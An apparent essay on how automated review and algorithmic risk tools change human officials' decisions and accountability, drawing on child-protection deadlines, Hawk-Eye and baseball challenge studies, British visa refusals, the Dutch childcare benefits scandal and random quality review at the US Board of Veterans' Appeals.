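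One social worker had not yet seen a child when her new manager pointed out that the question on the form was whether the child had been seen, not by whom. A teacher had seen the child, so the manager told her she could answer yes. The worker doubted that the assessment was worth doing that way.

Deadlines also affected whom staff chose to help. A team leader with 50 new reports in her inbox had to clear them by the end of the day, and said the team was really looking to close cases. Staff tended to treat anonymous reports as malicious. They routinely took no action on children over 13, assuming that these children had lived with their problems for a long time and must be resilient. In the files of open cases, the researchers often found that a child had gone through a series of assessments, each more serious than the last, before getting help.

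Correcting the record was also a burden. The system locked entries after 24 hours, and workers then needed special permission to change them. They asked for it when they had put a note in the wrong file but seldom to clarify an unclear sentence, so a lock that protects records against tampering can also leave unclear wording in place.

The workers complained about the form and the deadlines but followed them because their supervisors did, so none of this looks like trust in the computer. One worker explained that supervisors told staff to work towards the timescales because these were the indicators that went to the government. Some managers expected something different. One compared each assessment with the original report to check whether the worker had covered the family's history and noticed repeated concerns, so a dated but blank page would not have satisfied that manager.

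It is harder to say how much of this the computer system caused. Broadhurst, Wastell and colleagues (2010), in *Performing 'Initial Assessment'*, argue that formal procedures and computer systems meant to make children safer may have made them less safe. White, Wastell and colleagues (2010) blame the system's rigid targets for a range of unsafe practices. But the researchers had no comparison group and call the tone of their own account deliberately polemical. They also found that teams with fewer reports and more staff relied less on risky shortcuts. Overworked teams would have had to ration their time under any system, but the deadlines seem to have influenced what they gave up, which was mostly work the timer did not measure.

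### What the record captures, and who writes it

Officials in all these places paid attention to what their superiors could see. Whether the public benefited depended on how closely the record matched the purpose of the work and whether officials could change the record without changing anything else.

| Setting | What superiors could see | Source of the record | What could worsen unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
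| Telangana | Whether and when farmers got their money | Farmers | Officers' other duties |
| Bangladesh | How quickly offices handled applications | Dates in the application system | Bribes, wrongful rejections |
| Children's services | Whether staff met deadlines | Social workers | Knowledge of the child |
| Chinese courts | Departures from similar cases, steps taken, interventions | Case files and platform logs | How well a judgment fits the facts |

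Telangana had the best combination of a relevant measure and a record that was hard to fake. A farmer who cashes a cheque has received what the programme was meant to deliver, and the officer can't make the farmer tell the call centre that this happened. The dates recorded in Bangladesh were also hard to fake, but speed was only part of what applicants needed from a land office. The children's system did worst on both counts, because a completed form is a poor measure of a child's safety and the person under scrutiny could mark the form complete with most of it empty.

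These differences also affect how an agency should interpret an improvement. If monitored offices process more applications on time, the agency needs to check a measure that the officials don't know about or can't influence before it concludes that the service is better. Mattsson's survey of applicants provided such a check, and without it his scorecards would have looked like a complete success.

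A deviation warning in a Chinese court is a weaker measure than any in the two experiments. A farmer either was paid or was not, but the distance between a judgment and earlier ones shows only that the judge disagreed with her colleagues. She may have been corrupt or careless, or may have noticed something that made the case different. If the judge writes the account of the facts that the software compares, she could avoid a warning by describing the case to match other precedents, much as a Polish caseworker could choose which answer to enter.

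Conformity could also make the warnings more sensitive over time. In the sentencing example, the judge gives 30 months to people she thinks deserve 24. Those sentences enter the database, and the software compares later, similar cases with them. The average rises and the spread narrows, so if the software sets its limits by the spread of past sentences, even 30 months may eventually trigger a warning.

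## How do decisions change when an automated system can reverse them?

A Chinese judge who sets off a deviation warning can still keep her sentence if she is willing to defend it. Under automated correction, officials have no such choice, because the system's answer replaces theirs whenever the two differ. Officials who know that a system can reverse them may decide differently in the first place and make different mistakes, so even an accurate system may not be a pure gain.

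Sport offers the clearest measurements of this effect. Tennis officials call balls in or out without seeing the system's answer, so any change in their calls can't be due to deference to its recommendation. Cameras record where every ball lands, even when nobody disputes the call, so researchers can count both the balls wrongly called in and those wrongly called out. They can't count both kinds of mistake in bail or visa decisions.

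### Tennis officials began to call more balls in

Professional tennis first let players challenge calls using a system called Hawk-Eye in March 2006. Hawk-Eye uses six to ten cameras to reconstruct where the ball bounced. Its maker reports an average error of 3.6 millimetres. Line judges make the original calls, and a chair umpire can overrule them. When a player challenges a call, a large screen shows the reconstruction to everyone in the stadium, and the call is reversed if the reconstruction contradicts it. Players have two or three challenges per set and lose one only when the officials were right.

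Almog and colleagues studied 698 men's singles matches from 2005 to 2008, 109 without this review and 589 with it. Some tournaments had recorded ball positions before they allowed challenges, so the researchers could judge calls from both periods by the same standard. They inferred the officials' original calls from records of challenges and from clues such as who won the point. If a ball landed out but the player who hit it won the point, for example, the officials must have called it in, unless a challenge had changed the call. The researchers checked their method against video of 43 matches.

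Officials became more willing to call close balls "in" when their calls could be reviewed. Without review, they made mistaken "in" calls on about 25 percent of the balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line. With review, this rate was 8.6 percentage points higher. The rate of mistaken "out" calls on balls that landed up to 20 mm inside the line was 4.1 points lower.

These estimates are less certain than the number of matches suggests, because the matches without review come from only seven tournaments. The rise in mistaken "in" calls just misses the usual cut-off for significance (p = 0.052), and the fall in mistaken "out" calls could easily be due to chance (p = 0.256). There is stronger evidence of a difference between the two sides of the line, since the change just outside it exceeded the average change in the two nearest 20 mm bands inside it by 14.5 points (p = 0.034). But when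 the researchers used only events that appear in both periods, this difference shrank to 10.2 points and was no longer significant. Nobody assigned review to tournaments at random, so something else could have changed too, although a leading official of the time said that umpires' training and the instructions to line judges had stayed much the same.

There is no overall sign that officials took less care once players could challenge their calls. When the ball landed within 100 mm of the line, officials got 13.6 percent of calls wrong without review. The error rate was 1.1 percentage points lower with review, but the difference is not statistically significant. On strokes other than serves, the error rate fell by 2.3 points, though this evidence is also weak. On serves that landed within 20 mm of the line, it rose by 7.3 points from about 32 percent. Serves average about 150 km/h, compared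 with 83 km/h for other strokes. Closer attention may help an official judge a slower ball, but with a very fast one she may only be able to choose whether to risk wrongly calling it in or wrongly calling it out.

Earlier accounts of the study put more weight on accuracy. Kellogg Insight's *AI Has Entered the Court. Is This Changing Umpires' Calls?* (2024) reported that umpires' overall mistake rate had dropped by 8 percent, while their mistakes on close serves had risen by 22.9 percent. The November 2026 version gives nearly the same estimates, with a drop of 1.1 percentage points overall (about 8 percent of the base rate) and a rise of 7.3 points on close serves (22.9 percent of the rate for those serves). But it no longer treats the overall improvement as established, and its main finding is the shift from one kind of mistake to the other. Its explanation is also more cautious. *When the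 Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026), a study of baseball, reports that the 2024 version used a model that attributed the shift to the psychological cost of being overruled. The new version lists several possible causes and states that it can't separate them.

### Why a mistaken "out" call is harder to put right

If an official wrongly calls a ball in, the rally continues, and a successful challenge normally gives the point to the challenger. If she calls a good ball out, the rally stops and nobody can restart it from the same position. The chair umpire then has to award the point or order a replay, depending on whether the call hindered play, and the players can argue about that decision too.

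This difference may matter more to officials than how often players catch their mistakes. Within 100 mm of the line, challenges corrected 33.8 percent of mistaken "in" calls but only 21.6 percent of mistaken "out" calls. An official who wanted only to avoid reversals should therefore have called more balls out, but officials called fewer out.

A threshold calculation like the one for the visa officer shows what could produce the shift. Let p be the probability, in the official's judgment, that the ball landed out. Suppose that either mistake costs her 10, and that a reversal costs her another 5 in embarrassment. She calls the ball out when

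(10 + 0.338 × 5)p > (10 + 0.216 × 5)(1 − p), which gives p > 0.49.

Without review, her threshold would be 0.50, so review makes her very slightly more willing to call balls out. Now suppose the reversal of an "out" call carries a penalty of 20 instead of 5 for her, because it leads to an argument. Her threshold rises to 0.55, and she calls more of the doubtful balls in.

An official who cares only about the final result, and doesn't mind being reversed, could arrive at almost the same threshold. She loses nothing when a challenge corrects her mistake. Her expected loss is then 6.62 for a mistaken "in" call, because 66.2 percent of those go uncorrected, and 7.84 for a mistaken "out" call.

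| What matters to the official | She calls the ball out when p is above |
|---|---|
| Getting the call right, with no review | 0.50 |
| Getting it right and avoiding any reversal | 0.49 |
| Getting it right and, above all, avoiding a reversed "out" call | 0.55 |
| The final result only | 0.54 |

The last two officials behave alike, one to avoid an argument and the other to leave mistakes to the players who can have them corrected.

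Calls later in the same match help distinguish these explanations. Officials called fewer close balls in after a challenge reversed an "in" call, and more after one reversed an "out" call. An official who was content to leave mistakes to the players would have had little reason to adjust. The response to each reversed "out" call was also 8.9 points larger than the response to each reversed "in" call (p = 0.032), which suggests that officials particularly wanted to avoid repeating wrong "out" calls.

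This evidence has weaknesses. Players choose when to challenge. A reversal may also teach officials that they have been misjudging the ball, so some of the adjustment could be learning. Officials also reacted to challenges that upheld their calls, and once the researchers subtracted those reactions, the responses to the two kinds of reversal no longer differed reliably. Finally, the records don't identify individual officials, so they show only how a crew of up to ten people adjusted.

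Television replays could already expose officials' mistakes, but once players could challenge calls, a mistake could be reversed immediately in front of the players and the crowd. The officials were probably not reacting to the threat of a bad appraisal, because Hawk-Eye results did not count towards their grading for the first couple of years. The study can't rule out that human reviewers with the same power would have had a similar effect.

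### What correction is worth once officials respond

Almog and colleagues show that a tournament deciding whether to pay for Hawk-Eye can be misled if it counts the mistakes its officials make now and estimates how many the system would correct. They use the following figures for every 100 calls within 100 mm of the line.

| | Mistaken "in" | Mistaken "out" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original mistakes without review | 5.61 | 8.28 | 13.89 |
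| Original mistakes with review | 6.19 | 6.27 | 12.46 |
| Mistakes left after correction | 4.10 | 4.92 | 9.02 |

If officials had kept making the mistakes in the top row, challenges would have corrected 33.8 percent of the first kind and 21.6 percent of the second, or about 3.7 mistakes in all. The number of mistakes actually fell by about 4.9, from 13.89 to 9.02. If all mistakes are equally harmful and corrections cost nothing, review is therefore worth about 32 percent more than the simple method implies. The researchers also calculated how much harm each mistake must do for Hawk-Eye to pay for itself, using a charge of $50,000 per court per week and assuming 625 close calls. The figure is $2,174 by the simple method and $1,645 when the officials' response is counted.

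The conclusion changes if mistaken "in" calls do much more harm. Let c be the harm from a mistaken "in" call divided by the harm from a mistaken "out" call. Per 100 close calls, and measured in units of the harm from one mistaken "out" call, review is worth

1.89c + 1.79 if officials don't respond, and 1.50c + 3.36 if they do.

The two are equal when c is about 4. Above that, officials are moving towards the more harmful mistake, and the simple method overstates the value of review. For example, when c is 10, review is worth 18.4 units, not the 20.7 that the simple method predicts. Review still helps, but a tournament that bought it based on the higher figure might have overpaid.

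The 32 percent figure is better read as an illustration than a measurement. It uses raw figures, in which original mistakes fell by 1.4 per 100 calls. When the researchers adjust for differences between matches, the fall shrinks to 1.1 and is statistically uncertain. An agency can still apply the method. Before it buys a system to correct decisions, it should ask which mistakes its officials will make more often and who will bear them.

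### Baseball umpires and a smaller strike zone

Major League Baseball adopted a similar system in 2026. When a batter doesn't swing, the umpire calls the pitch a strike if it passed through the strike zone, an area above home plate, and a ball if it missed. The batter, pitcher or catcher can immediately challenge the call, and camera-based tracking determines the final ruling. Each team starts with two challenges and keeps those it wins. *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (Blum, 2026) reported that the system overturned more than half of the challenged calls in its first season, and that catchers were far more successful than batters.

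Lee and colleagues examined 4.1 million calls by 141 umpires from 2015 to August 2026. They measured where umpires place the edge of the strike zone separately from how consistently they apply it. In 2026 the edge moved inward more than the trend of the previous eleven seasons predicted. Consistency continued to follow its trend, so umpires had mainly changed their threshold for calling a strike rather than improved unexpectedly at seeing the pitch.

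As in tennis, the two kinds of mistake changed by different amounts. For four-seam fastballs near the edge of the zone, umpires wrongly called strikes on 41.9 percent of those outside it in 2015–2025, but only 25.0 percent in 2026. They wrongly called balls on about 15 percent of those inside it in both periods. For changeups, a slower pitch, the rate of wrongly called balls rose from 13.3 to 18.1 percent. Total mistakes fell for every type of pitch. Umpires had previously been too ready to call strikes, at least by the standard of the new zone, so shifting their threshold removed more mistakes than it added.

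Individual reversals had a brief effect. After the system changed a ball to a strike, umpires called a slightly larger strike zone for the rest of the game, mainly at the edge where they had made the mistake. After the opposite correction, they called a smaller zone, but this could be due to chance. Neither change was detectable by the start of the umpire's next game, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a small lasting effect.

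Challenges may not have caused the smaller zone. The league changed the official definition of the zone in the same year, and every umpire came under the new system at once, which left no comparison group. Lee and colleagues measured all seasons against one fixed zone, but umpires may have been learning the new definition. The league had also tightened the standards by which it grades umpires. *Your Final Pre-Robo-Zone Umpire Accuracy Update*, published on the baseball statistics site FanGraphs, reports that pitchers and catchers noticed early in the 2025 season that the zone seemed to have shrunk, a year before players could have a call reversed. If that change grew in 2026, it could be mistaken for a response to challenges.

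Comparisons within a game avoid most of these problems because the zone's definition and the grading standards stay the same. Almog and colleagues cite one such study, *Avoiding Being Caught* (Michopoulos and colleagues, 2026), which found that umpires' thresholds can shift during a game when the pressure from challenges is asymmetric. Pressure would be asymmetric if, for example, only one team had challenges left. An umpire who then favoured that team would be responding to the risk of reversal, since nothing about the pitches would have changed.

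Review may also reduce favouritism. Before 2026, batters with more All-Star selections generally got a smaller strike zone, which helps a batter. This advantage narrowed in 2026. An older system called QuesTec monitored umpires in some ballparks. According to a Southern Methodist University summary of the research, umpires judging pitches by pitchers of their own race were over one percentage point less likely to call a strike in parks with QuesTec than in parks without it. The researchers took this as a sign that umpires had favoured pitchers of their own race when nobody was monitoring them.

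### How a government office differs from a sports ground

Hawk-Eye comes close to settling whether an official's call was right. No system can do this for judgments about a visitor's intentions or a child's safety, where the official may also have information that the system lacks. Even in sport, organizers have had to choose what counts as a correct call. Lee and colleagues recount that early automated strike zones followed the rulebook closely and produced calls that players found unfamiliar, so the league designed a zone closer to what umpires already called. Professional tennis did not use Hawk-Eye review on clay courts in the period studied, partly because it might have contradicted the mark the ball leaves.

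If a system often reverses officials who are right, they may learn to predict its answer instead of finding the correct one, much as the employee Prendergast describes slants her report towards her boss's opinion. They may also blame the system for the reversals and keep making decisions as they did before. Almog and colleagues expect their results to apply mainly where the reviewing system is highly accurate.

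A fall in reversals can also mislead an agency when the automated check misses some kinds of mistake. Suppose benefits officers make 10 wrongful grants and 10 wrongful refusals in every 200 decisions. An automated check compares grants with tax records and reverses half of the wrongful ones, but it doesn't cover refusals. If officers decide as before, 15 mistakes remain. If they become more cautious and make 6 wrongful grants and 16 wrongful refusals, the check reverses 3 and leaves 19, only one fewer than the 20 mistakes made without it. Yet the agency sees reversals fall from 5 to 3 and may conclude that its officers have improved. In tennis, researchers could detect this kind of shift only because they had the position of every ball.

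The direction of the shift depends on which decisions the system can reverse. David Almog told Kellogg Insight that judges might release fewer people if an algorithm could overturn their decisions to release. By the same reasoning, they might release more if it could overturn only detentions. In tennis, both players can challenge, so officials risk a reversal whichever call they make. In a benefits office, officials usually risk a reversal on appeal only when they refuse a claim, and some refused visa applicants can't appeal.

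People often don't challenge decisions, even when doing so is easy. Lee and colleagues looked at ball and strike calls that were wrong by one to three inches. Batters challenged about 19 to 30 percent of these calls, and pitchers and catchers about 31 to 65 percent, although their teams still had challenges left. *Challenge or Pass?* (2026) describes a strike call against Starling Marte that ended an inning with two runners on base. Tracking data put the pitch outside the zone and his team had both its challenges, but he let the call stand. Players can't be sure that the umpire was wrong, and an unsuccessful challenge leaves the team with one fewer for later. Appealing can be harder for a refused claimant, who may have to read a legal letter, gather evidence and wait for months. Officials who notice that some groups rarely appeal have less reason to worry that their refusals of those groups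 will be reversed.

A reversal on a tennis court also comes within moments, while the officials remember the call and can adjust the next one. A benefits officer may have decided hundreds of other cases before an appeal succeeds, and may never hear the result. By then the correction may be of little use to the applicant, as it was for the delivery driver who was refused a British visa. Almog and colleagues consider an extreme case in which correcting a mistake is as bad as leaving it alone. The only benefit of review is then that officials make fewer mistakes in the first place. In the tennis figures, that benefit is about 1.4 fewer mistakes per 100 close calls, compared with 4.9 when correction has no drawbacks.

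## Who is answerable when the official, the reviewer and the system rely on one another?

When a visa officer uses software to assess applications and a manager checks her refusals, it can be hard to say who is responsible for a wrong one. The officer can say that the software labelled the file high risk and that her manager saw no problem. The manager can say that an experienced officer had read the papers, and the software's designers can say that their tool only advises. All of this may be true, and the applicant still can't find anyone who has to explain the decision.

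Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a superior, a court, an auditor, a parliament or a journalist. The actor has to explain and justify his or her conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. These can be formal, such as a fine, or informal, such as having to answer in front of television cameras. Consequences don't have to follow in every case, but for Bovens, an actor who faces no possibility of them is only supplying information. Like Friedrich, he notes that officials adjust beforehand to the criticism they expect.

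On this definition, a complete log of an officer's clicks doesn't make her accountable unless someone can question her about it. Some checks on her work don't hold her to account either. A system like Hawk-Eye, for example, controls the result by replacing a wrong decision, but nobody has to explain anything.

When several people have contributed to a decision, the forum also has to work out whom to question. Bovens describes four approaches. The forum can hold the whole organisation liable, call in the person at the top, treat any member as answerable for all, or judge each person by their own contribution. He considers the last fairer than blaming the top or the group. But it requires knowing what each person contributed, and people who relied on one another's work may not know that.

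### Two checks that fail together

A second check is most useful when the reviewer can notice what the official missed. The reviewer is less likely to do so if the official expects the reviewer to catch mistakes, the reviewer assumes the official has read the papers, and both have seen the same rating.

If officers make 100 mistakes and a manager catches 80 percent of them, whatever their cause, 20 remain. If instead 70 of the 100 came from a wrong rating that the manager also sees, and the manager catches only 20 percent of those, 56 of the 70 remain.

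| Source of the mistake | Mistakes | Caught | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong rating that both have seen | 70 | 14 | 56 |
| Anything else | 30 | 24 | 6 |
| Total | 100 | 38 | 62 |

An agency cannot detect this from the number of corrections. If it believes its managers catch 80 percent of mistakes and it sees 38 corrections, it will conclude that officers made about 48 mistakes and that about 10 slipped through, when in fact 62 did.

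Adding managers reduces missed mistakes slowly. Suppose each new manager also sees the rating and, of the mistakes the previous manager missed, catches a fifth of the rating mistakes and four-fifths of the others. A second manager then brings the number missed down to 46, and it takes six managers in all to bring it below 20. One manager who reached a view before seeing the rating might do as well as those six.

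These figures assume that officers make 100 mistakes with or without a manager. If officers relax because a manager will check the file, and so follow another 50 wrong ratings, they make 150 mistakes, 120 of them from following the rating. The manager misses 96 of those 120 and 6 of the other 30, which leaves 102. Applicants are then slightly worse off than if the officers had worked alone and made 100 mistakes.

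### The birth certificate in the file

British visa managers often missed mistakes even before the Home Office had its streaming tool. *Entry Clearance Decision-Making*, Vine's 2011 inspection of visa offices around the world, examined 1,477 refusals of people with only a limited right of appeal. Managers had reviewed 475 of these, or 32 percent, above the agency's 25 percent target. Vine still found poor decision-making in 144 of the reviewed cases, and in 34 he thought the errors undermined the refusal.

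An officer in Abuja refused a child permission to visit Britain with their mother and sister because there was no satisfactory proof that the woman was the child's mother. The birth certificate was in the file, but a manager reviewed the refusal and upheld it. An officer in Abu Dhabi refused a business visitor, doubting that they had the job they claimed, although the agency had already confirmed it with the employer. A manager reviewed that refusal too.

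Managers missed the problems in these 144 cases. Vine doesn't report how many they caught, but his other figures allow a rough estimate. He found problems in 515 refusals in total, which leaves 371 among the 1,002 that no manager had reviewed. That is 37 percent, compared with 30 percent of the reviewed cases. If officers made errors equally often in both groups, managers had dealt with roughly 18 to 26 percent of the problem cases they reviewed. The range depends on how many of those refusals they turned into visas, because those cases would have dropped out of the sample. The two groups probably differed, however, because managers had to review every refusal that accused an applicant of deception or of an earlier breach of the immigration rules.

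Vine had already recommended that the agency examine whether its targets were harming the quality of reviews. Under a target for the number of reviews, a manager gets the same credit for a glance as for a careful review. Some managers may also have read the officer's refusal notice without checking it against the papers. The notice in the Abuja case would have looked sound to anyone who didn't open the file, so it could have misled a manager just as a wrong rating would.

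### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, officials, managers and outside bodies failed for years to stop the tax authorities from wrongly accusing parents of fraud. The state pays part of parents' childcare costs in advance and later reclaims any overpayment. About 583,000 households receive this benefit, according to the Dutch data protection regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens.

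From 2013 the tax authorities used a "risk classification model" to decide which applications an official should examine. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the model gave each application points on several dozen risk factors, including whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Applications with low scores were approved automatically. Those with the highest scores went to an official, and the authorities immediately suspended those families' payments.

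The official could label an application as fraudulent, but she received no information about why its score was high, so she didn't know what to check. The score also depended on earlier official decisions. The authorities had developed the model from past applications that they considered correct or incorrect, so a new application scored higher the more it resembled one they had already found inaccurate. The model also adjusted itself over time. If those adjustments used the officials' latest findings, they could have created a feedback loop like the one critics alleged in the British streaming tool.

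The government told Amnesty that using citizenship in this way did not make nationality a risk factor. Amnesty replied that scoring people on whether they are Dutch is scoring them on nationality, even if the model scores all foreigners the same. Officials also singled out nationalities without the model. After a fraud alert involving 120 to 150 Ghanaian nationals, they investigated all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants.

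A more careful reading of the files would have protected some families but not others, because the rules were harsh. The authorities could reclaim everything they had paid, sometimes tens of thousands of euros, because a childcare contract lacked a signature. If they labelled someone a fraudster and wanted back more than €3,000, they assumed intent or gross negligence without checking, and the family lost the right to repay in instalments. The authorities also had to show that their fraud detection recovered enough money to cover its costs. An official could therefore have had reasons to confirm an accusation even if she didn't trust the score. Amnesty's account doesn't establish what individual officials believed, or whether they expected a superior to correct them.

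Many people could have stopped this, but each lacked something that Bovens's definition requires. Parents asked which information was wrong or missing, but the authorities refused to say, so parents could dispute the decision but had no explanation for it. Journalists, politicians and oversight bodies couldn't get meaningful information about the model. In 2016 and 2017, four public bodies warned that the design of the benefits system could quickly get people into serious financial trouble. One of them, the National Ombudsman, also reported in 2017 on the disproportionately harsh treatment of 232 families. These bodies could explain the problem to the government, but as Bovens points out, ombudsmen in many countries can't impose formal sanctions.

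In July 2020 the data protection regulator published its findings. Vaste commissie voor Financiën (2020), a paper from parliament's finance committee, refers to three breaches of data protection law by the benefits office. The junior finance minister later reminded parliament of having endorsed the regulator's conclusions (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2021). In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry concluded that the injustice to the victims was unprecedented, and the Cabinet resigned the following month. The Cabinet also admitted that the tax authorities had been more likely to investigate parents with a foreign or second nationality. By June 2021, 42,000 parents and carers had come forward as victims.

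The regulator fined the tax administration €2.75 million, according to the Dutch tax publication Nextens. Bovens calls this corporate accountability, in which the organisation answers for the result and nobody has to work out who did what. A weakness of fining a public body is that taxpayers pay the fine, including, in this case, the families the tax administration harmed. Amnesty cites a press report that prosecutors would not open a criminal investigation into the tax authorities. Bovens noted in 2007 that the Netherlands accepted criminal liability for local public bodies but not for organs of the state.

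Such tools are still disputed. In May 2026 a commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, according to NL Times' *recipients of childcare benefits with dual nationality*.

### Does the blame fall on the nearest person?

The most visible consequences of the Dutch scandal fell on ministers and the tax administration, but after some industrial accidents the public has mostly blamed the person closest to the machine. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares that person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", an operator who had limited control over a technological system takes the blame, which protects the system.

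One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve opened as designed but then stuck open, and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor core, so operators had to infer it from another tank. That tank stayed full, so they concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Less than two weeks later, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". A presidential commission described the plant's problems as systemic but also wrote that the accident would have been minor without human failures.

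Elish argues that the focus on the operators drew attention away from the people who designed the control room, the managers who had put off repairs, and the regulators who had allowed the delays. She doesn't claim that the operators did nothing wrong.

An official is in a similar position when they sign a decision but can't find out why a score is high. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 policy documents on such oversight. He argues that these policies allow agencies and suppliers to shift accountability for an algorithm's harms onto frontline staff, who can't reliably provide the oversight required of them.

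This seems to conflict with the evidence from Kentucky, where a recommendation may have protected judges from blame. But an official can take most of the blame for a bad outcome and still be safer following the software, because her choice depends on how the blame for one mistake compares with the blame for the other. Suppose a visa officer has a red-flagged file and cares only about blame. Wrongly refusing the applicant brings her 5 units of it, and wrongly granting the visa brings 10. With p as the probability that the applicant is ineligible, she refuses when

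10p > 5(1 − p), which gives p > 0.33.

If a scandal doubles both kinds of blame, she refuses when 20p > 10(1 − p), so her threshold is still 0.33. She has more reason to read the file closely, but she favours the flag as much as before. Her threshold returns to 0.5 only if following a wrong flag brings as much blame as departing from a right one.

Elish's cases can't show how these two kinds of blame compare, since nobody knows how the public would have judged the same operators if they had done the opposite. An experiment could compare them by giving people the same story of a harmful decision and changing only whether the official followed or rejected the software's advice. Raters in Almog's study marked freelancers down for relying on AI, and if the public judges officials the same way, officials would draw some blame simply for following the software. But those raters were predicting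 how well someone would sort images, and they might judge a caseworker differently after a child had come to harm.

Officials may also feel less responsible than others think they are. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc draw on earlier research that describes automation as a "moral buffer" because people feel less responsible for a decision when a machine seems to be in charge. Their own experiments can't show whether this happens, because they measured choices and not how responsible people felt.

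### When records make a decision easier to contest

Digital systems can also strengthen accountability, because they can keep the evidence, require reasons and record who did what. Vine's inspection gives some support for this, though it is also evidence that reviews can be perfunctory. In 201 of the 1,477 cases, he couldn't assess the decision because the office hadn't kept the applicant's documents. The Algiers office had kept none in any of the eight files he examined there. Where offices had kept the documents, he could compare them with the written reasons for refusal, and he found errors that the reviewing managers had missed.

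Many of those reasons were specific enough to be disproved, which helped. If an officer writes that an applicant has provided no proof of a job, the applicant can disprove this with an employer's letter. If she writes only that the file is high risk, or pastes in a standard paragraph as officers in Croydon did, the applicant has nothing to disprove. The Dutch parents were even worse off because they received no reasons at all.

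Whether a record improves accountability depends on more than its contents.

| | Easier to contest | Little or no easier |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | Name a fact that someone can check | Repeat the rating or a stock phrase |
| Evidence | Stays with the decision | Is missing, or consists only of the score |
| Decisions covered | Agreements and departures | Departures only |
| Reader | Forms a separate view and can change the outcome | Starts from the same rating, or can only advise |

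If officials must give reasons only when they depart from the software's output, the record is thinnest when the official, the manager and the software all agree. If they agree because each relied on the others, the record will contain little evidence of this.

The reader's power matters too. Vine had raised the missing documents in four other inspection reports, and the agency had accepted his recommendation each time. In November 2009 it had also told staff to keep relevant documents, but he still found the problem in refusals made after that. The agency had to answer him, but it seems to have faced few consequences when its offices didn't comply.

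Officials may welcome being checked. For his master's thesis, *Of rules and trust*, Galdames (2023) interviewed staff at several levels of Chile's Institute of Social Services, which uses algorithms to help decide who is eligible for pensions and other benefits. Those who felt most accountable as individuals favoured automated decisions. Galdames had expected that staff who were more aware of whom they answered to would be less willing to use the algorithms. He suggests that strict evaluation and audits gave these staff a reason to trust algorithms they couldn't inspect themselves. However, staff avoided blame when it was unclear who had authority over an algorithm or how it worked.

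That trust is reasonable if the auditors test the algorithm against evidence of their own, but misplaced if they are reassured mainly because experienced staff use it every day and rarely object. Interviews in one organisation can't establish which was true in Chile, and the staff would have felt equally confident either way.

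## Can review be arranged so that officials still use their own judgment?

Auditors can test software against their own evidence only if they open the right files. Selecting files for review because the official disagreed with the system steers auditors away from cases where both made the same mistake. An agency can change which files reviewers open, what officials must write down, when officials see the system's recommendation, whether reviewers see it, and what happens to an official whose override turns out badly.

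### Moving checks from disagreements to a random sample

Suppose a visa office makes 1,000 decisions a month. Officers agree with the software's label in 900 cases and depart from it in 100. Unknown to the office, 90 of the agreements and 20 of the departures are wrong. The manager has time to check 100 files. To keep the example simple, suppose also that he spots every mistake in the files he checks.

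| How the manager uses 100 checks | Wrong departures found | Wrong agreements found | Total found |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on departures | 20 of 20 | 0 of 90 | 20 |
| 50 on departures, 50 on agreements | 10 of 20 | 5 of 90 | 15 |
| Random sample of all decisions | 2 of 20 | 9 of 90 | 11 |

If the manager switches from checking every departure to checking a random sample of all decisions, he finds 9 wrong agreements he would have missed but misses 18 wrong departures he would have caught, so more applicants are left with a wrong decision. But the office also learns that about 10 percent of agreements are wrong, give or take six percentage points, which it could not learn by checking only departures.

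The switch looks better if officers respond to it. Every decision now has the same 10 percent chance of a check, so an officer can't avoid the manager by following the label. Suppose officers therefore disagree more often and prevent n mistakes on balance. The random sample leaves 0.9 × (110 − n) mistakes, while checking every departure leaves 90. The random sample is better when

0.9 × (110 − n) < 90, which gives n > 10.

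The figures from Croydon and the Polish job centres don't reveal how large n would be.

An agency can also compromise, as in the middle row. Ho, Marcus and Ray (2021), in *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication*, a draft report for an American federal body that advises agencies on procedure, describe "stratified" sampling, in which reviewers choose cases at random but take more of certain kinds. They warn that officials may concentrate on the kinds they expect reviewers to sample more and neglect the rest. In the middle row, a departure is still nine times as likely to be checked as an agreement.

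Choosing cases for review by their outcome can be worse. In the early 1980s, the Social Security Administration began a review that at first targeted judges who granted disability benefits unusually often. Those judges could easily have concluded that the agency wanted fewer grants. Lawsuits and political opposition eventually ended the review.

Random checks also have limits. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, points out in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that sampling usually happens after a decision has taken effect. By then the person may have suffered harm, and people outside the sample get no help. An agency can avoid the first problem by sampling draft decisions, as an American veterans' tribunal does.

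### Random review at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

The Board of Veterans' Appeals hears cases from American veterans who dispute benefits decisions. For years, a team of staff attorneys read a random 5 to 10 percent of its judges' draft opinions. If they found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct the draft before the Board issued it. The Board wanted to measure its accuracy and reduce remands, in which a court sends a case back to be decided again.

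*Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) compared reviewed and unreviewed decisions in nearly 600,000 veterans' cases from 2003 to 2016. Review had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often the court sent cases back. The estimates were precise enough that the study is unlikely to have missed a large benefit.

The programme seems to have failed because of what its reviewers counted as a mistake. The Board told Congress and the public that 91 to 95 percent of its decisions were accurate. But according to *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, a summary from SIEPR, the Stanford institute where Ho works, the court sent back nearly three-quarters of the appealed decisions that reviewers had passed as free of error. Veterans choose which decisions to appeal, so this is not an error rate for all cases, but the gap still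 suggests a very lenient standard. Stricter reviewers would have corrected more drafts but also lowered the accuracy rate by which others judged the Board. Ho and colleagues conclude from internal records that this conflict probably explains why the programme didn't work.

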